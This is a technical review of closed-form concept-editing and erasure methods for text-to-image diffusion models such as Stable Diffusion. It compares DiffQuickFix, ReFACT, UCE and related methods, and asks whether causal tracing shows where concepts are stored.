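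The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the length of the key. When $\lambda = 1$, the edit moves the matrix's output halfway to the target for a key of length 1, and 99% of the way for a key of length 10. Basu and colleagues don't report their $\lambda$, so the strength of their edits is unknown. Orgad and colleagues tested a wide range of values on eight validation edits. They measured generality, the share of images that showed the change for related prompts, and specificity, the share that correctly stayed the same for neighbouring prompts.

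| λ in TIME | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 100 makes little difference, which suggests that the combined keys in TIME have large norms. Only extreme values protect the neighbours much better, but at those values the edit fails on most related prompts.

### The fine-tuning methods it competed with

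Basu and colleagues compared DiffQuickFix with two methods that change the U-Net by gradient training. One is Concept Ablation, from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023). It trains the model on 1,000 of its own generated images to predict the same noise for a prompt with "Grumpy Cat" as for the same prompt with "cat".

Concept Erasure, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), uses guidance in reverse. It trains the U-Net to make its prediction for "Van Gogh" match the original model's prediction without a prompt, minus the change that the name would normally make. Erasing an artist's style takes 1,000 training steps.

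### What DiffQuickFix achieved in 2023

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the ten concepts from Kumari and colleagues' prompts. Five are styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann), and five are objects or characters (cat, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). Basu and colleagues added five facts, such as the US president and the British monarch. They measured success by the CLIPScore between the new images and the removed concept. This score should fall if the edit works, but a spoiled image would also lower it.

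| Edit | Text compared with the images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating facts | The outdated fact, such as Donald Trump as president | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Updating facts | The correct fact, such as Joe Biden as president | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Removing 50 artists at once | The artist's name | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Biden was president at the time. The differences between the scores are small, so it helps to compare them with a known mismatch. Before the edit, when the model usually drew Trump, the caption naming Biden scored 0.22, so a picture of the wrong person scores roughly 0.22. After the edit, the two captions almost exactly swapped scores.

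Some of these edits added a fact that the model lacked. For the vice president, the unedited model drew a mixture of US politicians, and for the captain of England's Test cricket team, it drew a random English cricketer. Basu and colleagues mapped these titles to Kamala Harris and Ben Stokes, but they don't give a score for each fact.

For single styles and objects, DiffQuickFix lowered CLIPScore by about as much as the two fine-tuning methods did. The same edit in any of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers had no such effect.

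Removing several concepts at once only requires more pairs in the sum. Basu and colleagues removed all ten test concepts with one edit, with scores similar to those from removing each concept separately. After this edit, prompts for R2D2 produced generic robots. The 50 artists came from a list of those whose styles Stable Diffusion reproduces well. They included painters as well as the photographer Ansel Adams and the architect Zaha Hadid.

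The paper claims that DiffQuickFix takes under a second and is 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning. Its comparison lists 1 second per concept for DiffQuickFix and about 6 and 6.5 minutes for the two baselines, which makes it 360 to 390 times faster. An edit would have to take around 0.4 seconds to be 1,000 times faster, which is plausible because TIME edits 32 matrices in that time, and their average size is about the same as that of $W_{out}$. A few minutes per concept is tolerable for one artist but burdensome for someone processing thousands of requests.

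### Side effects on other concepts

To look for side effects, Basu and colleagues removed each of the ten concepts and generated images of the other nine. CLIPScore was essentially unchanged. However, the test is fairly easy because most of the nine have little to do with the removed concept, and the edit barely changes the matrix's output for a vector that hardly overlaps with the key. Removing Van Gogh, for example, was bound to affect R2D2 less than Gauguin. The paper also gives no scores for other concepts after the edit that removed 50 artists. That edit's many keys would cover far more directions.

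Orgad and colleagues gave TIME a harder test. After the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, they checked that cats, foxes and wolves did not turn green. Across 104 edits, the share of images of such related concepts that were still correct fell from 90% to 68%. With 82 edits at once, it was 47%. These numbers don't carry over to DiffQuickFix, which changes a different matrix, but they show how much the same formula can alter concepts close to the edited one.

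Orgad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole text encoder. This took ten minutes, gave a worse trade-off between generality and specificity, and often led to incoherent images, so an edit isn't safe just because it is confined to the text encoder. DiffQuickFix changes only one matrix and penalises the size of the change, which may explain much of why it works better, but none of these studies compared the two methods directly.

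### Where the edits fail

After removing Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues tried prompts that don't name him, and "starry night painting" still produced his style. The phrase shares no token with "Van Gogh", so its vectors in the first layer may overlap very little with the key. They expect that adding the phrase as another key-value pair would fix this, but the editor would have to think of every such phrase in advance.

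After the edit, the model did not produce Van Gogh's style for the misspelling "van gog" or for "a house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear". The second result is harder to interpret because the formula gives little reason to expect the edit to affect a prompt with such different words. The unedited model may not have produced much of Van Gogh's style for that prompt either.

Edits to places have the same problem. After Basu and colleagues mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edit changes how the text encoder processes the name but leaves the U-Net's association between Paris and the tower intact.

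The U-Net's weights are unchanged, so the model can still draw everything it could before. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised prompt could probably bring a removed concept back, and that someone with access to the weights could fine-tune the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings to restore the style. Anyone who can run the edited model on their own computer can more easily replace the edited matrix with the original, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's published CLIP encoder without changes.

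DiffQuickFix is best suited to operators of image services who run the model on their own servers and want to stop ordinary prompts from producing a style. It offers little protection in a model that people can download.

### Protecting neighbours explicitly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE, 2023), a major step in closed-form erasure, appeared around the same time as DiffQuickFix. It edits the cross-attention matrices and adds a list of concepts to protect. Each protected concept adds another pair to the sum, with the concept's original output as the value. These pairs let the editor choose where to apply protection, whereas the $\lambda$ term in DiffQuickFix protects every direction equally.

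This kind of protection is a compromise, because least squares minimises the total error and can leave some error on every pair. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that the edit must still change a protected concept that overlaps enough with the target. They instead require that the change to the matrix, multiplied by any protected vector, be zero. The edit can then use only the directions at right angles to all the protected vectors.

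Extending the two-dimensional example shows what this costs. Here (0.6, 0.8) is the protected vector.

| Vector | No protected pair, λ = 0.1 | Protected pair added, λ = 0.1 | Strict protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.13, 0.87) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.53, 0.87) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), not on the list | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.75, 0.25) |

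Strict protection moves the key all the way and leaves the protected vector unchanged. But it also moves (0, 1) a long way, though the original edit did not affect it. This side effect is milder in 768 dimensions, where many free directions remain, than in two, where only one does. The closer the target is to the protected concepts, the larger the change has to be in the remaining directions. If the target is an exact combination of protected vectors, no edit is possible.

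The method works well in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed ten kinds of object and five artistic styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier checked the objects, and a CLIP model checked the styles. The table gives averages, with the loss on other concepts in percentage points.

| Method | Removed object still recognised | Loss on other objects | Removed style still recognised | Loss on other styles |
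|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.9% | – | 79.5% | – |
| Concept Erasure (fine-tuning) | 7.2% | 19.5 | 21.0% | 8.8 |
| UCE (closed form) | 7.8% | 6.7 | 14.5% | 1.1 |
| Double Projections (closed form) | 0.8% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 0.5 |

The closed-form methods took seconds, and in this comparison they also did less damage than Concept Erasure. Some failures don't show up in the averages. After UCE was used to remove golf balls, for example, the classifier still recognised them in 56% of images. The comparison does not include DiffQuickFix, so its side effects on this harder test remain unknown.

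Even strict protection allowed a small loss on other concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the position embeddings and self-attention in the text encoder, which make a word's vector in a real prompt differ from its vector on the protected list. For FLUX, a newer image generator, they therefore moved the edit to the embedding layers of the text encoders, before self-attn-0, where information from different words first mixes. The removed objects were recognisable in 1.0% of images, compared with 23.9% for UCE, and the losses on other objects were 0.6 and 2.2 points respectively.

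### Problems that remain in 2026

Larger models can be harder to edit. Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty SPACE* that closed-form erasure is less effective on SDXL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method repeats a closed-form update that also leaves 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights at zero, and it improves both erasure and resistance to adversarial prompts. Repeating the update is less simple than solving once, but it still avoids training by backpropagation.

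The "Starry night" problem also remains. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises closed-form methods for failing on concealed or adversarial prompts, and proposes using images as well as text to define what to remove from the model. RECE stays closer to the original approach. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), it alternates between a closed-form edit and a calculation that finds an embedding for the next edit to target. This automates part of the search for phrases the editor missed, although it finds embeddings rather than actual wording.

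That paper is mainly about requests that arrive one after another, such as artists' complaints to a company. DiffQuickFix removed 50 artists' styles in a single calculation, with all the pairs known in advance. If a fifty-first artist complains later, the company can recompute the edit for all 51 from the original matrix, or edit the already edited one. Editing again is simpler, but it can disturb the earlier changes wherever the keys overlap, so a removed style might partly return.

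## Does a successful edit show that the knowledge is stored there?

When DiffQuickFix edits the layer that causal tracing singled out, Van Gogh's style disappears from the images. This alone doesn't prove that the layer stored the style, because the same edit might also work in other layers. Basu and colleagues therefore applied DiffQuickFix separately to each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers. They removed styles and objects, updated facts, and used CLIPScore to compare the images with the attribute in the original caption. Editing layer 0 lowered the score as intended, while editing any of layers 1 to 11 left it high and produced images much like the unedited model's.

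The edit's success is the best evidence that the location matters. The tracing study tested only whether the output of self-attn-0 is enough to restore the style. In the edited model, the embedding of "Gogh" is still clean, but changing this one layer removes the style, so the model seems to need the layer's normal output as well.

But the control is less independent of the tracing result than it looks, because both experiments replace one layer's output with output from another run. An edit to self-attn-4 could fail because of what earlier layers have already added to the stream or what later positions have already copied from the name, and a restoration there could fail for the same reasons. The two experiments would then agree even if neither detected where the encoder stores anything.

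A smaller doubt is that the edits may have differed in strength, which depends on the length of the key. If the team used the same $\lambda$ for every layer and the keys are shorter in later layers, the edits there were weaker.

### Editing an MLP instead

The control covers only self-attention layers. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits one MLP in the same encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The MLP computes $W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and ReFACT changes $W_{proj}$, which holds 0.24% of the model's parameters.

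To make "the President of the United States" produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, the method works as follows.

1. Run several prompts that contain the title, and average the inputs to $W_{proj}$ at "States", the last subject token. This is the key, $k^*$.
2. Put a trial vector in place of the MLP's output at "States", and adjust it by gradient descent. The aim is to bring the encoder's end-of-text vector close to the one for "Joe Biden" and keep it far from those for "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions. The result is the value, $v^*$.
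3. Change $W_{proj}$ so that it converts $k^*$ into $v^*$ with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution, which Arad and colleagues took from work on language models:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

Here $W$ is the original $W_{proj}$, and $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$, whereas DiffQuickFix falls short of its target by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. ReFACT is slower because it has to search for the value, which takes it up to two minutes per edit.

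Arad and colleagues tested it on two datasets. Edits in the TIME dataset change default assumptions, such as the colour of roses. Edits in RoAD, which they created, change who fills a role or what an object looks like. Efficacy is the share of successful images for the edited prompt. Generality again covers related prompts, and specificity covers neighbouring prompts.

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
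|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME dataset | TIME | 83.23% | 64.08% | 75.95% |
| TIME dataset | ReFACT, layer 9 | 98.19% | 88.02% | 79.18% |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.18% | 42.74% | 75.36% |
| RoAD | ReFACT, layer 7 | 93.38% | 86.80% | 95.44% |

RoAD puts TIME at a disadvantage, because TIME is designed for old and new prompts that share words, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The criterion for success is also lenient, since an image passes if a CLIP model scores it as even slightly closer to the new description than to the old one.

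The search for the best layer is more informative about storage than the final scores. Arad and colleagues tried editing each MLP except the last, using small validation sets. The table shows five of these eleven layers, with the geometric mean of generality and specificity as a combined score.

| Layer | Efficacy, TIME dataset | Combined score | Efficacy, RoAD | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
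| 0 | 92.5% | 77.7% | 100% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 78.9% | 100% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 79.0% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 81.7% | 100% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 81.6% | 99.6% | 93.4% |

Causal tracing found no causal MLP in this encoder, yet ReFACT works in the MLPs of all eleven layers tested, with an efficacy of at least 91%. The choice of layers 9 and 7 is based on small differences, and the RoAD validation set has only ten edits, so the choice may be due to chance.

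Arad and colleagues also used ReFACT to study where the encoder represents emotions. They edited prompts for male and female doctors to show six emotions, such as anger and surprise, and generated 50 images per emotion for each layer. They found that edits to lower layers changed the faces more, and concluded that these layers encode more about emotions. But lower layers may simply be better places to insert an emotion, because more attention layers remain to pass it on.

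### Editing eleven layers at once

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to hundreds of concepts. Its method, EMCID, also edits MLPs in the text encoder and searches for a value for each concept. The search has the added goal of making the U-Net predict the same noise for the old prompt as for the new one, and takes up to 92 seconds per concept. A closed-form calculation then writes all the values into several MLPs, starting with the lowest, and takes under ten seconds for 300 concepts.

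Xiong and colleagues chose the layers by searching all possible ranges, using 100 edits that each replaced one kind of object or animal with a similar one. Wider ranges made the edits stronger but damaged other concepts more. The best compromise was layers 0 to 10, which covers every MLP except the last. For artists' styles, which needed smaller changes, they used only layers 7 to 10, and erased up to 1,000 styles.

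Xiong and colleagues explain their choice of layers by capacity, since a large number of edits needs more weights to hold them. The best layers for writing new associations therefore need not be the layers that held the old ones. The number of layers edited, eleven for timber wolves and four for Van Gogh, probably doesn't show how many layers the encoder uses to store each concept.

The last MLP runs after the final attention layer, so changing its output at the subject's token cannot affect the end-of-text vector. A search that scores candidate values by that vector therefore gives them all the same score, whatever the last MLP contains.

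### Editing the U-Net's cross-attention

TIME and UCE leave the encoder alone and edit the key and value matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. LocoEdit, from the 2024 paper by Basu and colleagues, does so only in the few layers that LocoGen selects, which is two of the 16 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each key matrix it minimises

$$\sum_i \|W_K c_i - W_K' c_i'\|^2 + \lambda \|W_K - W_K'\|^2$$

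where $W_K'$ is the original matrix, $c_i$ is the encoder's final vector at "Gogh" in one prompt, and $c_i'$ is the corresponding vector in a prompt for an ordinary painting. The value matrices get the same treatment. The encoder still produces its usual vector for Van Gogh, but the edited layers respond as if it came from the other prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit removed styles about as well as DiffQuickFix and updated facts better. It did slightly worse on objects, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the edit changing only some of an object's features.

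Edits to Van Gogh's style have succeeded in the encoder's first attention layer, in many of its MLPs and in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. If a successful edit proved storage, the model would store the style in all of these places. Some duplication is possible, but this would contradict the claim that the encoder keeps such knowledge in a single layer.

### Why all these edits can work

The results are compatible because the methods get the new value in different ways. DiffQuickFix takes it from another prompt, while ReFACT and EMCID search for a value that produces the desired result from the chosen layer.

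Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token just before the edited layer adds its output. Let $s'$ and $v'$ be the stream and the layer's output at the last token of the target phrase. Inserting the borrowed output gives

$$s + v' = (s' + v') + (s - s')$$

The last bracket is the error left from everything the encoder computed before this layer. As with restoration, self-attn-0 leaves the fewest errors, and here the only one is the difference between two embeddings.

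An optimised value can correct this error. The vector $v' + (s' - s)$ would reproduce the target's stream exactly at that token. ReFACT does not calculate this vector, but its search can find one with a similar effect. The published loss does not penalise long vectors, so the value can also be large enough to outweigh what is already in the stream.

ReFACT succeeded in 99% of the images on the TIME validation set when it edited the MLP in layer 10, even though only one attention layer follows that MLP. The eleven earlier attention layers could already have copied information from the subject to the end-of-text and padding positions. The inserted vector probably overrides much of that information, although the edited matrix also acts on those positions directly. Either way, the edit could succeed even if the MLP in layer 10 did not hold the original association.

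The methods also change different types of layer, and the papers do not test every combination.

| Matrix | Value borrowed from another prompt | Value found by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention output, encoder | DiffQuickFix works in layer 0 but not in layers 1 to 11 | Not tested |
| MLP output, encoder | Not tested | ReFACT works in each of layers 0 to 10 |
| Cross-attention keys and values, U-Net | TIME, UCE and LocoEdit work | Not tested |

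Testing the two remaining combinations in the encoder would help to separate the effect of layer type from the effect of using an optimised or borrowed value. If an optimised value worked in self-attn-4, DiffQuickFix's failure there would be due to the borrowed value, and the algebra suggests that this is likely. If borrowed values failed in every MLP, ReFACT's success would be due more to optimisation than to layer type.

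Arad and colleagues infer that MLPs are better to edit than attention layers. They gave TIME two of ReFACT's features, editing only the end-of-text token and aiming directly at the target prompt, and its combined score on RoAD did not improve. However, none of the variants gave TIME an optimised value, so the comparison does not test the main difference between the methods.

Another of their experiments shows how much the editing method matters even when the location stays the same. They fine-tuned the MLP matrix in layer 9 to make the Tower of Pisa look like the Eiffel Tower. Afterwards, "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced the tower without the couple, and prompts for the Colosseum also produced the Eiffel Tower. A poor edit can therefore suggest that the knowledge isn't stored at a location even when it is.

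### Tracing and editing in language models

Researchers had already found a similar mismatch in language models. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME, the method that ReFACT adapts. ROME rewrites the output matrix of one MLP. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. The study traced 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to replace each with a false one at various layers.

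Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect for a fact and the success of editing that fact there was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But this can't account for the whole result. The team repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

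Tracing was most useful on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject. Even there, ignoring the tracing result and choosing an early or middle layer worked better. The paper says "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggests that one edited layer can override information that several others contribute.

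The paper does not dismiss causal tracing. Tracing pointed to the last subject token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But the researchers think tracing shows where information is present as the model runs, which is a different question from where to edit the model. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily confirm a tracing result.

The study covers short factual prompts in two language models, so its numbers do not carry over to CLIP. Its method would not transfer directly either, because tracing in CLIP selects the same layer for every attribute, which leaves little variation to correlate with editing success. ReFACT's layer search is a rough equivalent, since edits succeed in MLPs that fail the tracing test.

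Tracing one fact can also give different answers depending on the prompt's wording. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring edits and demonstrates it on GPT-2 XL, tracing the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts.

| Prompt, to be completed with "Paris" | Layer selected by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
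| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

When Benz and colleagues reworded a fact about the Space Needle, the location found by tracing moved from layer 18 to layer 14. Their evidence comes from case studies, and they note that the results tended towards the same region of the model. The results cast doubt on naming a single layer more than on tracing in general. The CLIP tracing study used only one template per attribute, so a similar test with reworded captions would be useful.

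### Does editing the located layers work better?

The LocoEdit results are one argument against this scepticism. Basu and colleagues report that editing only the cross-attention layers LocoGen selects works better than editing all of them. If location were irrelevant, restricting the edit should not help.

The evidence is a set of example images for objects and facts, in which editing every layer sometimes gives the wrong result. The comparison has no scores and leaves out style. Editing all 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 also changes eight times as many matrices as editing two, so it could do more harm simply because the edit is larger. A better control would edit two adjacent layers elsewhere.

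LocoGen's results suggest that the selected layers would do better in this comparison, since LocoEdit changes the weights to imitate LocoGen's change of prompt. As with DiffQuickFix and self-attn-0, the edit closely resembles the experiment used to choose its location. Its success is good evidence that the text has a strong influence at those layers, but does little more to show that they store the style.

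In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues narrowed down where this influence passes. They compared prompts with and without an artist's name and identified the key and value neurons whose activity differed most. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons in the selected layers weakened the style. Switching off additional neurons removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, probably because the same neurons carry other visual information.

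Localisation can be useful for editing even if it doesn't reveal where knowledge is stored. Tracing found the one self-attention layer where a value taken from another prompt works, which lets DiffQuickFix avoid a compute-heavy search. ReFACT and EMCID chose their layers by trying them out, and their choice of layer can be less exact because they optimise the value.

### Removing knowledge or redirecting a name?

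An edit might overwrite the model's knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like, or it might redirect the name to something else and leave that knowledge intact. Either would change the image for "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the edit only redirected the name, a prompt that describes the style without naming Van Gogh should still produce it.

DiffQuickFix's edit did not work on the prompt "starry night painting", and EMCID has a similar problem even though it edits several layers. After Xiong and colleagues erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model could still produce *The Starry Night*, so they had to erase the painting's title as a separate concept. They think the model memorised this painting because it is so famous.

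Updating a role is redirection almost by definition. After an edit gives the title of Prince of Wales to Prince William, the model should still draw Prince Charles when asked for him by name, and RoAD's specificity score includes such prompts. ReFACT also needs a target that the model can already draw. Before ReFACT could give a role to a person the model could not draw, Arad and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on pictures of that person with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model new subjects.

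The snowbird may be the clearest example. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws this bird incorrectly when the prompt says "snowbird" but correctly when it says "junco", a more common name for it, so the model already had the visual knowledge and lacked only the link from the name. Xiong and colleagues used EMCID to redirect 140 such names to better-known ones. An image classifier's confidence in the right answer rose by an average of 0.57 for simple prompts and 0.35 for more varied ones.

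ReFACT's edits, however, generalise beyond the exact words edited. Editing "A cat" also changed images of a "kitten", and editing "Apple" affected "Granny Smith". Deeper MLPs may produce similar keys for words with related meanings, in which case the edit redirects a whole concept instead of a single name. Even then, the edit doesn't change the weights that generate images of cats and apples.

An edit to a language model gives some further support for redirection. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, words associated with South Africa first appeared among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored fact with another, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as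 the old one. This single example suggests that the edit bypassed the model's usual way of retrieving the fact.

Redirection is therefore the better explanation for the edits in Stable Diffusion. The architecture makes this nearly certain for DiffQuickFix, because the unchanged U-Net can still produce brushwork when given the original encoder's vectors.

The encoder may still store a kind of visual knowledge. CLIP was trained to match captions with images, so its vector for Van Gogh could describe colours and textures as well as identify a painter. $W_{out}$ in self-attn-0 helps to produce that vector, and the edit overwrites its contribution. But any matrix that processes the name also contributes to the vector, and an edit could overwrite that contribution even if the matrix only prepares the word for later layers.

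One could look for visual knowledge in self-attn-0 without generating images. The test would measure how similar painters' vectors are before and after the layer, for pairs with similar styles and pairs with different styles. If the layer's output grouped painters by style and their word embeddings did not, the layer would be adding information about appearance. If the grouping appeared only several layers later, self-attn-0 would look more like an early step in recognising the name.

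### Should erasure target the encoder or the U-Net?

If these edits mostly redirect names, it matters which network a developer changes to keep a concept from returning. Changing the U-Net's cross-attention matrices is also a form of redirection, so it may not overcome the limits of DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder. TIME, UCE and LocoEdit change how the U-Net responds to the text but leave the weights of its ResNet, self-attention and feedforward layers unchanged. Removing the style itself would require changing the weights that produce it, which probably also help produce other styles.

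The encoder has a practical advantage, since one change there reaches all 16 cross-attention layers. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, EMCID preserved other artists' styles only slightly better than UCE when each method erased fewer than 100 styles. Beyond 500, it was far better, and UCE had badly damaged the model's general ability to produce images. On the 140 misunderstood names, UCE failed to correct them and lowered the CLIPScore for ordinary captions from 26.62 to 12.71, compared with 26.24 for EMCID. (These scores are on a scale 100 times larger than the earlier ones.)

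That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of network, because EMCID also optimises its values and uses statistics from a large set of captions to protect other concepts. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit are more closely matched, since both borrow their values and use nearly the same formula. Basu and colleagues tested them on 320 ordinary prompts about objects in four locations.

| Model | CLIPScore after editing a style | CLIPScore after editing an object |
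|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix, encoder | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit, U-Net | 29.99 | 29.40 |

The U-Net edit did slightly less damage, but the differences are small. These tests also measure side effects on ordinary prompts, not whether an erased concept stays erased. Comparing the two networks on that question would require training each with the same objective and changing the weights by the same amount. The test would then use prompts that describe the erased concept indirectly as well as prompts that name it, and measure both how often the concept returns and how much other concepts are damaged.

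## Does the pattern hold in other image generators?

Basu and colleagues found one causal layer in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and many in its U-Net. They looked for this pattern in three other models and found it in one. They traced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in an appendix to their 2023 paper. In 2024, they extended the tracing to SDXL and DeepFloyd IF and compared all four models.

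| Model | Text encoder | Causal layers in the encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | Self-attn-0 only | Many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP ViT-H | Self-attn-0 only | Many |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | No single layer | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | No single layer | No strong ones |

### The same result in a larger CLIP encoder

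The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 46 attention and MLP layers, compared with 24 in version 1.4, and was trained separately. Restoring self-attn-0 at the last subject token again recovered the image, while restoring self-attn-3 or self-attn-9 did not. The appendix shows example images of this, and a few in which DiffQuickFix removes Van Gogh, Monet and R2D2 by editing the same layer. The finding therefore holds for both sets of weights, and the causal layer is still the first one even though the newer encoder has nearly twice as many layers.

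This replication also helps to test whether later layers fail because the padding has already copied the name, as may happen in version 1.4. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined the padding in several other models. For 500 prompts with ten images each, the researchers replaced either the padding vectors or the prompt vectors with "clean" ones from a prompt containing only padding. They then measured how much the new images differed from the normal ones using KID, a distance that is lower when images are more similar.

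For Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same encoder as version 2.1, replacing the padding gave a distance of 0.02, and keeping only the padding gave 31.09. The padding contributes almost nothing, yet self-attn-0 is still the only causal layer, so copying into the padding can't be the general reason later layers fail. The end-of-text token and any words after the name could still receive a copy of it.

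### SDXL has two encoders to repair

SDXL runs the prompt through two CLIP encoders and joins their vectors end to end at each token position. Each key matrix in the U-Net's cross-attention layers therefore has one part for each encoder:

$$W_K c = W_1 c_1 + W_2 c_2$$

Suppose both encoders receive noise and restoring a layer in the first one fully repairs that encoder's output. The key still has an error of $W_2(\tilde{c}_2 - c_2)$, where $\tilde{c}_2$ and $c_2$ are the second encoder's corrupted and clean vectors. The values also keep an error from the second encoder. A layer could therefore be fully causal within its own encoder and still fail to restore the image.

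Whether this happened depends on how the experiment handled the two encoders, which Basu and colleagues don't specify in the main text or in the appendix on tracing. There are three natural options, and a failure would mean something different in each.

| Noise added to | Layer restored in | Possible meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders | One encoder | The other encoder is still noisy |
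| One encoder | The same encoder | The clean encoder already supplies the subject, so there is little to restore |
| Both encoders | Both encoders | No matching pair of layers is enough |

Only the last option would be a fair equivalent of the original experiment. It is easy to set up for self-attn-0, since both encoders have a first layer, but harder for deeper layers because the encoders differ in depth. Until someone reports this test, the SDXL result is weak evidence that the pattern does not hold inside CLIP.

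The result for SDXL's U-Net is also less clear than the table suggests. The main text describes the causal layers as "extremely sparse", while an appendix caption calls the distribution "slightly sparse" compared with Stable Diffusion 2.1. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, each grouped with a self-attention layer and a feedforward layer, so even 5% of its layers is about 11. Because SDXL has about three times as many layers as version 1.4, each may contribute less, and fewer would then pass a fixed threshold alone.

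LocoGen, which replaces the prompt in a few cross-attention layers, gave more consistent results. Every Stable Diffusion model tested had small windows of layers that control an attribute. In SDXL, a window of three layers starting at layer 45 controls style, and a window of five starting at layer 15 controls objects. OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, has the same controlling layers as the original, so fine-tuning on new images apparently did not change their location.

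### Does the pattern require CLIP alone?

Basu and colleagues conclude from these four results that a unique causal layer arises only when a CLIP encoder "is used by itself". This fits all four models but has not yet been tested on others. It also combines two claims, since the SDXL result suggests that the number of encoders matters and the DeepFloyd result that their type does.

DeepFloyd's encoder, T5, is a language model trained on text without images. It is much larger than CLIP, and its attention runs in both directions, so each token can draw on the whole prompt. Any of these differences might remove the single causal layer.

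T5's two-way attention is a plausible cause. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", CLIP's causal mask prevents "house" from receiving information from the name, which comes later. In T5, "house can receive information about Van Gogh in the first layer, and in a corrupted run it can receive the noise too. Restoring one layer's output at "Gogh" may therefore leave noise at any other position in the prompt, including those before the name, which CLIP's mask would have protected.

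But the direction of attention may not explain everything. Park and Jo's language models with two-way attention still showed strong early effects at the last subject token. Toker and colleagues found that T5 needs many layers to build up a representation of a rare animal, so it might have no single early causal layer regardless of the direction of its attention.

The result for DeepFloyd's U-Net is even harder to explain. Basu and colleagues report no strong causal layers there, but they don't explain why. The text encoder's attention pattern gives no obvious reason, because the test copies clean activations directly into the U-Net.

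Tracing Lavi-Bridge, a model included in *Padding Tone*, would separate some of these possibilities. It connects a U-Net to a single encoder, the language model LLaMA, which has one-way attention like CLIP. If tracing found a single causal layer in LLaMA, CLIP's training on images would not be essential. The test would be imperfect because Lavi-Bridge's developers adapted LLaMA to image generation. Lavi-Bridge's padding holds so much information that images made from the padding alone were closer to the normal ones (a KID of 0.48) than images made from the prompt tokens alone (7.37).

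### Why closed-form edits fail in DeepFloyd

LocoGen located influential cross-attention layers in DeepFloyd, but their position depends on the prompt. Three layers starting at layer 6 control "The British Monarch", while the layers that control "The President of the United States" start at layer 12. Editing those layers with LocoEdit still did not work well.

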